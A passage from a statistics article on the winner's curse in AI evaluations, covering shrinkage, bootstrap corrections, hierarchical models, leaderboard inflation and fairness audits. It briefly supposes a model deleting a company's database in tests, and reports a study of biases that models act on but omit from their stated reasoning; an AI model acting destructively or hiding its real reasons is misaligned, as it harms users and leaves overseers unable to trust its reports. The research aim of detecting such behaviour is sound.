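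In the earlier suite, one axis has a true effect of 12 points, so its raw estimate is almost exactly right on average. An evaluator who sets τ at 2 points would still cut that estimate from 12 to 6. One who estimates τ from the suite would cut it to about 8, because the outlier raises the observed variance from 8 to about 11.5. The other 39 axes would then be shrunk too little, keeping about two thirds of their estimates instead of half.

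The same thing happens in a well-known baseball example, a simulation based on 18 players' batting averages. James–Stein reduced the total squared error by 39%. But the best player, Roberto Clemente, had a true average of .346, and his shrunken estimate fell below this in all 1,000 simulated seasons. The typical error of his estimate rose from .049 to .077. Baseball fans would have known that Clemente had led the league for several years and did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters.

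One reply is to cap the shrinkage, as Efron and Morris proposed in 1972 under the name "limited translation". If the cap is one standard error, no estimate in the forty-axis suite can move by more than 2 points. In the baseball simulation, this cap reduced Clemente's typical error to .056 and kept most of the gains for the other players.

Another response is to use a heavy-tailed prior, which allows for an occasional very large effect. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) mentions a related family of estimators for cases where most true effects are zero or nearly zero. The next table compares the methods when the standard error is 2 points. The heavy-tailed prior is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have a standard deviation of 2, the same as the bell curve.

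| Method | Estimate of 4 | Estimate of 6.1 | Estimate of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 4.0 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Bell-curve prior | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Bell-curve prior, capped at one standard error | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 1.5 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

The cap protects the outlier but undoes a third of the correction to an ordinary top result of 6.1. The heavy-tailed prior does better, because it shrinks 6.1 as much as the bell curve does and leaves 12 mostly unchanged. Its weakness is with estimates between those two, such as 8, which becomes 4.0 under the bell curve and 5.3 under the heavy-tailed prior. Forty results can't show which prior is right, because hardly any of them are that large. The evaluator has to choose a prior based on knowledge of similar models, preferably before seeing the results.

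The evaluator can also shrink the estimates for different kinds of axis separately. Suppose that thirty demographic axes have true effects with a standard deviation of 1 point, and ten axes about dangerous behaviour have a standard deviation of 4. Shrinking them all in a single pool would keep 54% of every estimate. Separate pools would keep 20% of the demographic estimates and 80% of the others, so a 10-point result on dangerous behaviour would become 8.0 instead of 5.4. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* extends this idea to any known characteristic of the axes, by using the slope of the density among axes that share it. But smaller pools give less reliable estimates of the spread, and an axis in a pool of its own gets no shrinkage. An evaluator who chooses the groups after seeing the results could therefore exempt any result from shrinkage by putting its axis in a separate pool.

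Collecting more data on the suspicious axis solves the problem better than any choice of prior. With 10,000 prompt pairs instead of 625, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and even the bell-curve prior would reduce an estimate of 12 only to 11.3.

Shrinkage applies to the size or frequency of an effect, but some safety findings concern whether a behavior occurred at all and how severe it was. If a model deletes a company's database in 3 of 625 tests, an evaluator may reasonably shrink the estimated rate of 0.5%, but the three deletions still happened, and comparing them with results on other axes doesn't make them less severe.

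### Pooling in AI evaluations

AI researchers have used models of this kind for some time, mostly for purposes other than correcting the size of a top result. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compared pairs of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, across many data sets. By analysing all the data sets jointly, they estimated the differences in accuracy with less error than the usual method of averaging the results on each data set separately.

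In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested an early version of Claude for discrimination in hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and found discrimination both for and against some groups. They used a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect for each demographic attribute and lets individual decisions depart from it. This kind of model pools the decisions, so an unusually large gap on one decision moves towards the average. It does not pull the average effects of age, gender and race towards one another, so it would not correct the overstatement that arises when someone compares those attributes and reports the largest effect.

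The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has made the fullest case for pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for hierarchical models that group questions by benchmark, benchmarks by broader domain, such as coding, and domains by language model. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then lowers the estimates for other reasoning benchmarks.

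In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the questions is 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance at about two thirds, midway between the two domains. Most of that change comes from giving the domains equal weight, which an evaluator could do without a hierarchical model. Luettgau and colleagues partly acknowledge this, but add that doing so would not give a reliable standard error.

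The second example pools two language models, two domains and four benchmarks. The shrunken estimates were similar to the raw averages because, with 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark, sampling error was small compared with the differences between benchmarks. The conclusions also matched those of ordinary tests. GPT-4o outscored Claude on two of the benchmarks, with intervals of 47–53% against 34–40% on one and 80–83% against 75–78% on the other.

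Pooling and the prior both matter more when data are scarce. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The real gap was 37 points, and thousands of questions overrode the prior. If Claude had scored similarly on only 20 questions per domain, the same prior would have shrunk the gap to about 2 points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking in advance what a prior implies, and anyone adapting their models to a small bias suite should do so.

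They also state that hierarchical models need no adjustment for multiple comparisons, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page makes the same point about adding more models or benchmarks. This is Dawid's argument again, and it likewise holds only if the model pools the results from which the evaluator picks the headline result and the prior roughly matches how much the true effects vary.

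Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is harder to accept. They treat two models as performing equally if the narrower interval lies within the wider one. By that rule, the gender and nationality effects in the earlier table would be equivalent, since the interval for gender (1.4 to 5.0) lies within the one for nationality (−1.9 to 5.1). Yet the nationality effect could be 5 points in one direction or almost 2 in the other. The wide interval reflects a lack of data, which isn't evidence that two effects are the same.

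The third example covers 165 AI agent tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 100%, so repeated attempts added little information. Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, and this fitted the data better than a model without separate rates. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later used the same software to measure how sensitive the estimates are to the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. The paper also reports that hierarchical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation.

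The US standards agency NIST published guidance on such models in February 2026. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises it, with results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The guidance distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. To estimate the second, NIST demonstrates a mixed model that pools the questions by treating the difficulty of each as a draw from a shared distribution. The mixed model hardly changed the estimated accuracy of each language model and gave narrower confidence intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

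Neither the British nor the American examples involve selecting the worst of many measured biases. Narrowing the intervals while barely changing the estimates would leave a headline figure of 6.1 points about where it was. An evaluator has to pool the forty axes themselves to reduce it to 3.1.

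## Resampling experiments on benchmarks: the inflation measured directly

Real evaluations lack the known true effects of the forty-axis example, but researchers can still measure the overstatement by picking the winner on some of the test items and scoring it on the others. Most of these experiments use capability benchmarks, where many language models attempt the same tasks and the highest score is the headline result. Each model corresponds to an axis in a bias suite.

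### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks. A researcher splits them at random into two halves, finds the model with the highest score on the first half, and checks that model's score on the second. The second half wasn't used to choose the model, so the score on it is statistically unbiased. If the winner scored 80% on the first half and 78% on the second, the difference is 2 points. A single difference is mostly noise, so the researcher repeats the split many times and averages the differences.

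Only the tasks differ between the halves. The model, its recorded answers and the grading stay the same, and if the benchmark was in the model's training data, that raises the score on both halves. The average difference therefore measures only the inflation caused by which tasks happen to be in the sample.

Xu and colleagues did this for 14 leaderboards from five families of benchmarks, with 200 splits each. On all 14, the winner scored higher on average on the half used to select it than on the other half. The mean difference across leaderboards was 2.38 points and the median was 1.9. Three small tests, with 50 to 114 tasks each, account for half of the sum of the 14 differences. Halving a benchmark also increases the inflation. If the leading models are about equally good, the inflation on the full benchmark is smaller by a factor of √2, so the mean would be about 1.7 points.

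### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Splitting leaves only half the tasks for choosing the winner. Xu and colleagues therefore use the m-out-of-N bootstrap to correct the score on the full benchmark. It treats the benchmark's N tasks as if they were the whole population, so each model's score on all of them counts as its true score.

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each task drawn. For 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues set m to 500^0.9, or 268.
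2. Find the model with the highest score on this sample, and subtract the same model's score on all N tasks.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because a sample of m tasks is noisier than the full benchmark.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

The ordinary bootstrap sets m equal to N, which treats the observed gaps between scores as real differences between models. Suppose two equally good models score 79% and 78%. The first model wins too often in ordinary resamples, so the bootstrap underestimates how much luck contributes to winning. Smaller samples are noisier, so the 1-point gap matters less.

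Resamples that are too small also make real gaps between models hard to detect. In one simulation, two models had true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, so the better model nearly always scored higher and there was almost no inflation to correct. The correction still subtracted 0.18 points when each resample had m = 268 tasks, and 0.82 points when m = 41.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by applying it to the half of the tasks that selected the winner. The average error across the 14 leaderboards fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The table shows five of these leaderboards, with all figures except the number of tasks in percentage points.

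| Benchmark | Tasks | Overstatement on half the tasks | After correction | Adjustment to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 4.4 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 500 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| WildBench, prompts from real users | 988 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

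The correction reduced the error on 12 leaderboards and increased it on two, including the pooled LiveBench. Both have a clear leader, so there was little inflation to remove.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew each model's true score, and compared several ways of correcting the winner's score.

| Correction | Average overstatement left | Typical error (root mean square) |
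|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes did poorly here, lowering the winner's score by only 0.3 points, at least partly because it pooled 173 models of very different ability. The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed most of the average overstatement, but a corrected score was still typically off by about 1.5 points, because this kind of correction removes systematic error and leaves most of the random error.

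### How secure is first place?

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. In Xu and colleagues' snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 systems tied for first with 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. This is the average of the corrections for first and second place, and the correction for first place alone is 1.12 points.

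During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should claim a record only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. That is only a rough guide, because the old record was inflated too and both systems attempted the same tasks. Comparing their results task by task would be a better test of whether the new system is ahead.

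Xu and colleagues propose a format called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), which combines the adjusted scores with how often each system takes each rank across the resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places, and the third system took 26.4%.

RULER also gives each system a range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its results, and it keeps adding systems to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 of the 173 systems, but that number depends heavily on the method. It rises to 29 if the ranges cover 99% of the results. If the resampling instead groups tasks by software project, the top tier has only four systems, though the estimated inflation barely changes, from 1.12 points to 1.16.

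Across the 14 leaderboards, the adjustment to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeds 1 point on seven. Twelve have more than one model in the top tier. The two largest adjustments are for tests with only 50 tasks. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the top score falls from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of 81 models share the top tier. The inflation shrinks slowly as tests get larger. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to half a point, and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point.

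The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, and it treats those tasks as a random sample of a wider population. Because it reuses one recorded set of answers, it misses random variation in how a model words its responses or how an AI judge rates them. It also doesn't correct for models having trained on the test tasks.

### The lowest score is too low

If several models are about equally good, the one that comes last has probably had bad luck with the tasks, so its score understates its ability. In Tau2-Bench's airline test, which had seven models, the selecting half overstated the first-placed model's score by 4.35 points on average, was almost exactly right about the fourth, and understated the fifth by 2.02 points.

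In the forty-axis suite, the most negative estimate is exaggerated by as much as the most positive one. The model looks fairest on the axis with the estimate closest to zero. In absolute size, that estimate averages about 0.1 points, but the true effect averages 1.1. An evaluator who concludes that the model is unbiased on that axis is also mistaking luck for a property of the model.

### Similar candidates share their luck

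Language models often get the same questions wrong on a test, and these correlated errors reduce the overstatement. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured this effect in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They tested one small language model on 4,000 MMLU-Pro benchmark questions in eight configurations, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt. They treated each configuration's score on all 4,000 questions as its true accuracy, then simulated contests that used only 64 questions.

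When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was too high by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the winner's score was too high by 18.9 points on average. Part of this difference arises because a score based on 8 questions is 2.8 times as noisy as one based on 64. But the largest of the eight errors was 4.7 times as large with separate questions as with shared ones. Dividing 4.7 by 2.8 leaves a factor of about 1.7 for the luck that configurations share when they answer the same questions, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their errors.

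Viakhirev and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of questions among the candidates inflated the winner's score more than sharing all the questions with every candidate. This held in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge, which also covered three other language benchmarks and some simple classifiers. The inflation from splitting was a median of 4.9 times as large. Sharing takes more computing time, since every candidate has to answer every question.

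None of these experiments used a bias suite, where errors may be less alike from probe to probe. For example, a gender probe and an age probe can start from the same CV but change different words in it.

The experiments also show that formulas based on bell curves can overestimate the inflation when scores are close to 100%. For three sets of classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, with eight test items each, such a formula predicted an inflation of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual inflation was 2.1 to 2.4. Luck could raise these scores only slightly because a score can't exceed 100%. For the highest rate of a rare failure, the formula gives an underestimate. If a model fails 1% of the time on each of forty axes and the evaluator uses 100 independent prompts per axis, the highest measured failure rate averages 3.6%, but the formula gives 3.1%.

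### Tuned prompts

Developers often try many prompts on one small set of questions and report the best prompt's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures how much that score overstates the prompt's true performance, using up to 100 prompts and 200 questions, two small language models, and three text-classification tasks. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. With 100 prompts and 100 questions, it reached 8.8 percentage points.

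Many of the prompts were effectively near-duplicates. By two different estimates, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, and a hundred of them were equivalent to about two to four independent prompts. A correction that treated every prompt as independent overshot so much that it was worse than no correction.

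These low counts are hard to reconcile with an overstatement of 8.8 points. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 5 points, so even the highest score among four equally good independent prompts would be overstated by only about 5 points. The counts are probably more useful for identifying similar prompts than for estimating the size of the inflation.

The inflation nearly vanishes when a few candidates are tested on many questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used automatic tuners to search for good prompts for 11 language models on maths and law questions. Each search produced a shortlist of at most ten prompts, which they tested on more than 1,100 new questions. Their reporting method, SIREN, splits those questions in half ten times. Each time, it gives more weight to the prompts that do better on one half, then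 scores the weighted mixture on the other half. The final result is the average of the ten scores.

The best prompt's score on all the questions averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. Most of that gap arises because the reference value is close to the average for the shortlist, which the best prompt should beat even without the winner's curse. SIREN's weights rise so slowly with accuracy that a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

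### The winner may not be the best model

*The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the model in first place was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time in data that imitate a public leaderboard of open models. The paper recommends publishing a confidence set, a list of models that includes the true best in at least 95% of repeated tests. An evaluator builds one by dropping only the models that trail another by more than chance could plausibly explain, after allowing for the number of models compared. The resulting sets contained 8 to 35 models.

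A low chance of having found the best model may not be a serious problem. If ten models are almost equally good, each has about a 10% chance of coming first, but any of them would perform nearly as well as the best. In the contests with 64 shared questions, Viakhirev and colleagues found that the winner was on average only 0.44 points less accurate than the best configuration, although its reported score was 3.1 points too high. Similarly, in the forty-axis suite, the true effect on the headline axis is on average 1.2 points below the largest true effect in the suite, but the evaluator overstates it by 3.1 points.

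Rankings can also survive years of selection. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models stayed in largely the same order. Viakhirev and colleagues cite the study as finding that repeated tuning to the old test sets does not explain the drop. Test size probably helped keep the order stable. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, so chance could do little to reorder the models. Chance can reorder models much more easily on a test with 50 tasks, because the standard error is much larger.

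### Results that never reach the leaderboard

Resampling a leaderboard can only reveal selection among the results on it. The 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants with independent errors and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high by about 2 standard errors on average. Variants from one developer usually differ somewhat in quality and have partly correlated errors, so the actual overstatement would be smaller.

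Apart from the developer, only the operator of the leaderboard has all 27 results and could make the correction.

### When new data repeat the old error

Scoring the winner on new items corrects for luck, because the luck is different each time, but it doesn't correct for other kinds of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies programmes that use data to make decisions, such as which city a refugee should settle in. Nobody can observe whether a refugee who went to one city would have found work in another, so researchers fit a statistical model to past placements, use it to choose the best assignment, and then use a fitted model again to predict how much that assignment would raise employment. Of 55 management papers that reported gains from optimised decisions, 53 relied on fitted models to estimate those gains.

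Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no reassignment could change the overall employment rate. They fitted models to 33,000 past placements and optimised the placement of 1,000 new arrivals across 43 locations. With the type of model used in one influential study, the predicted gain was around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce a large predicted gain when there is no real one, though it doesn't show that the programmes in those studies failed.

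Splitting the data does not reliably solve this. Suppose a fitted model overrates one city for a group of refugees who have rarely gone there, and the optimiser sends the group there because of the error. A second model, fitted to separate data, has equally few such cases and the same simplifying assumptions, so it is likely to repeat the error and appear to confirm the gain. Sometimes even unlimited data would not help. In one of Bastani and colleagues' examples, the benefit of a treatment rises with the dose, then drops steeply to zero just before the maximum. A straight line fitted to these data always recommends the maximum dose.

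Benchmarks usually avoid this problem because every model attempts every task, but some evaluators save money by running only part of a test and predicting the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried one such method, PromptEval, on maths questions. With 5% of the results, its estimate of the best prompt's score was about 10 points below the score from the complete results. With 20% or more, the estimate was within about half a point.

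AI judges can cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator uses one to rate how respectful a model's responses are, and the judge wrongly marks down responses that mention a particular religion. Religion could show the largest measured bias for that reason alone, and repeating the measurement with new prompts and the same judge would reproduce the result. To find the mistake, the evaluator would need people to rate a sample of the responses.

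## Audits that search many groups and attributes for the worst bias

A fairness audit often compares how well a model works for different groups of people and reports the gap between the best and worst results. This gap is usually larger than the true gap, because chance tends to raise the best result and lower the worst.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found an upward statistical bias in all six measures of disparity they examined, including the ratio of the highest result to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. Their simulations split 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. If a model were right 90% of the time for every group, the gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy would average about 2 percentage points with five groups of 1,000 people. With 150 groups of about 33 people, it would average about 26 points, because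 by chance the highest group would usually score 100% and the lowest about 74%.

This makes it hard to compare attributes that have different numbers of groups. Suppose a model doesn't discriminate by age or language, and an evaluator splits the same 5,000 people first into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups. The average gap is about 6 points by age and 12 by language, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model discriminates more by language than by age.

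### Correcting the spread between groups

There is no simple correction for the gap between the best and worst group, but there is one for the variance between groups. As in empirical Bayes shrinkage, Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured results, and replace a negative result with zero.

An auditor also needs a margin of error, which usually comes from the bootstrap, but resampling adds more noise to the sampling noise already in the data. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true standard deviation of accuracy across groups is zero, but sampling error alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. In the bootstrap samples it rises to about 8 points, so subtracting the sampling variance once no longer removes all the noise.

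For a group of n people with accuracy p, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. The variance in a bootstrap sample is 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n², which is almost twice as large. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts this larger amount. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated audits of 100 groups.

| People per group | True accuracy | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
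|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% for all | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 90 | 80% for all | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10 to 90 | 10% to 90% | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny. People aged 85 to 95 made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Without the correction, the intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which looks like a significant disparity by race and by age, but they included zero once the double correction was applied.

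The corrected result does not show that the model treats the groups equally, because a real disparity could also lie within those intervals. But the uncorrected result was not good evidence of a disparity, because a variance is positive whenever the measured rates differ at all, so its uncorrected interval would exclude zero for almost any model.

### A résumé test in the news

In 2024 three Bloomberg journalists tested whether OpenAI's models favour some names over others. They gave the models eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs, attached names typical of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women, and asked for a ranking. According to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024), they repeated this 1,000 times and reported that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups strongly enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination. In one widely quoted result, names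 typical of Black women came first for a software engineering job 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group.

An unbiased ranker would put each of the eight groups first 12.5% of the time on average. But in any 1,000 rankings, chance would make the shares differ, with the lowest averaging 10.9% and the highest 14.1%. A result of 11% for the worst group is therefore about what an unbiased model would produce. The four-fifths rule, a common American benchmark, flags groups selected less than 80% as often as the most-selected group. With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, an unbiased model would fail it more often than not.

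In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post on an interview-practice company's blog, Lerner reanalysed the published counts with a chi-squared test, which checks whether all eight shares together are more uneven than chance would make them. For software engineers, the p-value was 0.47 with GPT-3.5 and 0.17 with GPT-4. The 36% figure fits these results if it means that the best group came first 36% more often than Black women, or about 15% of the time. It is hard to reconcile with them if the best group came first about 17% of the time, because rankings that uneven would have a p-value below 0.01.

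Lerner goes too far in the other direction by saying that the data contain no evidence of racial bias. The post's table lists p-values of 0.0000 for GPT-3.5 on two of the four jobs, financial analyst and HR specialist, and these results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all eight tests. GPT-4's results were not significant for any job, but a test with 1,000 rankings could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

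A much larger experiment, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, has since found biases of this kind. An and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. The models favoured women and were biased against Black men. The Bloomberg test's conclusion that names can matter was therefore correct, although its software engineering result was weak evidence for it.

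### Bounding and flagging many groups at once

Auditors increasingly look at combinations of attributes, because a model may work well for women and for Black people but badly for Black women. The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which six attributes, including ethnic background with nine categories and nationality with twelve, produce 2,592 groups. Many of these would contain only a few people, and a model's accuracy on a group of one person can only be 0% or 100%.

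One earlier method multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so noisy results from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this removes protection from the people who may need it most. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes even if the model is wrong about every member.

They suggest that the auditor decide openly who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" treats the model as fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" does the reverse. If the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 25 people, the group passes the optimist's test with a measured accuracy of 56% but needs 84% to pass the pessimist's. Their formulas for these thresholds ignore the number of groups tested. Under the optimist's rule, a developer can make a failure harder to detect by collecting less data.

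*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a method for each purpose. The first, certification, bounds the disparity in every group, and all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

1. Measure each group's disparity, such as its false positive rate minus the average for everyone.
2. Resample the data and record how far each group's disparity moves from its original value.
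3. Adjust these movements for group size, since small groups move more, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and find the value that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the samples. Scaled back to each group's size, this value is the margin of error.

The bootstrap works here because it measures the error in each group's disparity directly, whereas noise always inflates a variance. Estimates for overlapping groups, such as Black men and Black men under 25, tend to have similar errors, and the resampling accounts for this. In one artificial example, a prediction method was right 90% of the time overall. With 1,275 overlapping groups, Cherian and Candès could still guarantee that it was right at least 80.2% of the time for every group that spanned a fifth of the range.

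The other method flags groups with unacceptable disparities. Cherian and Candès applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They divided 6,781 people into 58 groups by race, gender and age, and flagged the groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. They consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate, so they controlled the false discovery rate at 10% instead of requiring every flag to be right.

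The certification bounds all hold simultaneously, so an auditor can safely quote the bound for the worst group. A flag is evidence that a group's disparity exceeds 5 points, but the measured disparities of flagged groups are still too large on average.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a faster calculation. The method gives each person in the data a weight and works out how uneven the weights must be for the weighted data to show a particular disparity. If nearly equal weights are enough, that disparity is plausible. In the paper's simulations, the intervals came closer to the intended coverage than bootstrap intervals and took several orders of magnitude less computing time. On the COMPAS data, the method flagged African-American men under 25, whom COMPAS rated high-risk more often than average.

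But their certification is weaker than Cherian and Candès's, because it issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data are consistent with zero disparity in every group. With little data, almost any model would qualify, which is the problem with the optimist's test.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead tests whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets in advance. For formal findings, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the disparity and reports a violation only if that bound is above the tolerance. It also offers more sensitive tests for early warnings, which allow more false alarms.

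Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and a group has a measured disparity of 6.1 points with a standard error of 2. The lower bound is 2.8 points, so the auditor reports a violation. But if the auditor chose this group because it was the worst of forty, the bound must be corrected for that choice. A Bonferroni correction lowers it to about 0.1 points, and the auditor can no longer conclude that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. The method also requires the auditor to decide beforehand which direction counts as harmful. For audits of several non-overlapping groups, Tang, Xie and Zhu combine the method with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

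### Automated searches for hidden biases

These audits all start from a list of groups that someone chose. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) let language models write the list. They looked for attributes that change a model's decision but that the model rarely mentions in its written reasoning. They tested seven language models from 2025 on decisions about job interviews, loan approvals and university admissions.

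For each task, OpenAI's o3 model read 30 applications and proposed attributes that might influence a decision, from gender to writing style. A second model wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third removed attributes whose two versions also differed in other important ways. This left 90 attributes for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions. Arcuschin and colleagues then dropped those that a tested model already often cited as reasons for its decisions, and tested the rest on 766 to 2,500 applications each.

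They used McNemar's test, which looks only at applications where the two versions received different decisions. If b of these applications favour the version with the attribute and c favour the version without it, the effect is (b − c)/n for n applications, and it is about (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors from zero. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher when the application described a minority applicant. The published figures imply that about 150 of 1,490 decisions changed, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against, which puts the effect more than seven standard errors from zero.

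Arcuschin and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes tested. They also discarded an attribute if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions. The search found 52 hidden biases, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points with an average of 3.4. All the gender biases favoured women and all the racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. Some attributes were less obvious. For example, two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish.

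Only 67% of the paper's 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, probably because the intervals are too wide rather than because a third of the biases are false positives. They were calculated as if the two versions of each application came from unrelated applicants, so ordinary differences between applicants count as noise. The interval for the 6.0-point effect runs from 2.7 to 9.3, whereas one that used the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6. Every reported bias had already passed a paired test much stricter than the 5% level.

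Two other checks support the findings. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the whole loan search five times on one model, Gemma 3 12B, with different random seeds. They found a gender bias every time, biases about English proficiency and formal tone four times, and a bias towards ethnic minorities twice, and no run contradicted another. The runs all used the same set of loan applications, though, so a chance pattern in that set could recur in each run. In the second check, they instructed a model to apply hidden biases, and the search detected 34 of 40, always in the right direction.

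### Are the reported effects lower bounds?

Arcuschin and colleagues compare their hiring effects of 3 to 5 points with effects of 6 to 12 points from an earlier study. They write that their own figures "should be read as lower bounds", because the strict threshold, the early stopping rules and the quality check on the rewritten applications suppress borderline results.

A strict threshold misses many small biases, so the search undercounts them, but the sizes of those that pass are overstated on average. The search also excludes biases that models mention openly, some of which were much larger. In one test, changing an applicant's address to the employer's city raised interview rates by 20 points. The largest hidden bias may therefore not be the model's largest bias, but excluding the openly mentioned ones does not make the reported figures for the hidden ones too low.

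The p-values in the paper's worked examples imply standard errors of about 0.7 to 1.1 points. When roughly 80 attributes are tested, as in hiring, the Bonferroni threshold is about 3.4 standard errors. The next table applies the earlier threshold formula to a standard error of 0.8 points, so an effect must measure at least 2.7 points to pass.

| True effect (points) | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Exaggeration factor |
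|---|---|---|---|
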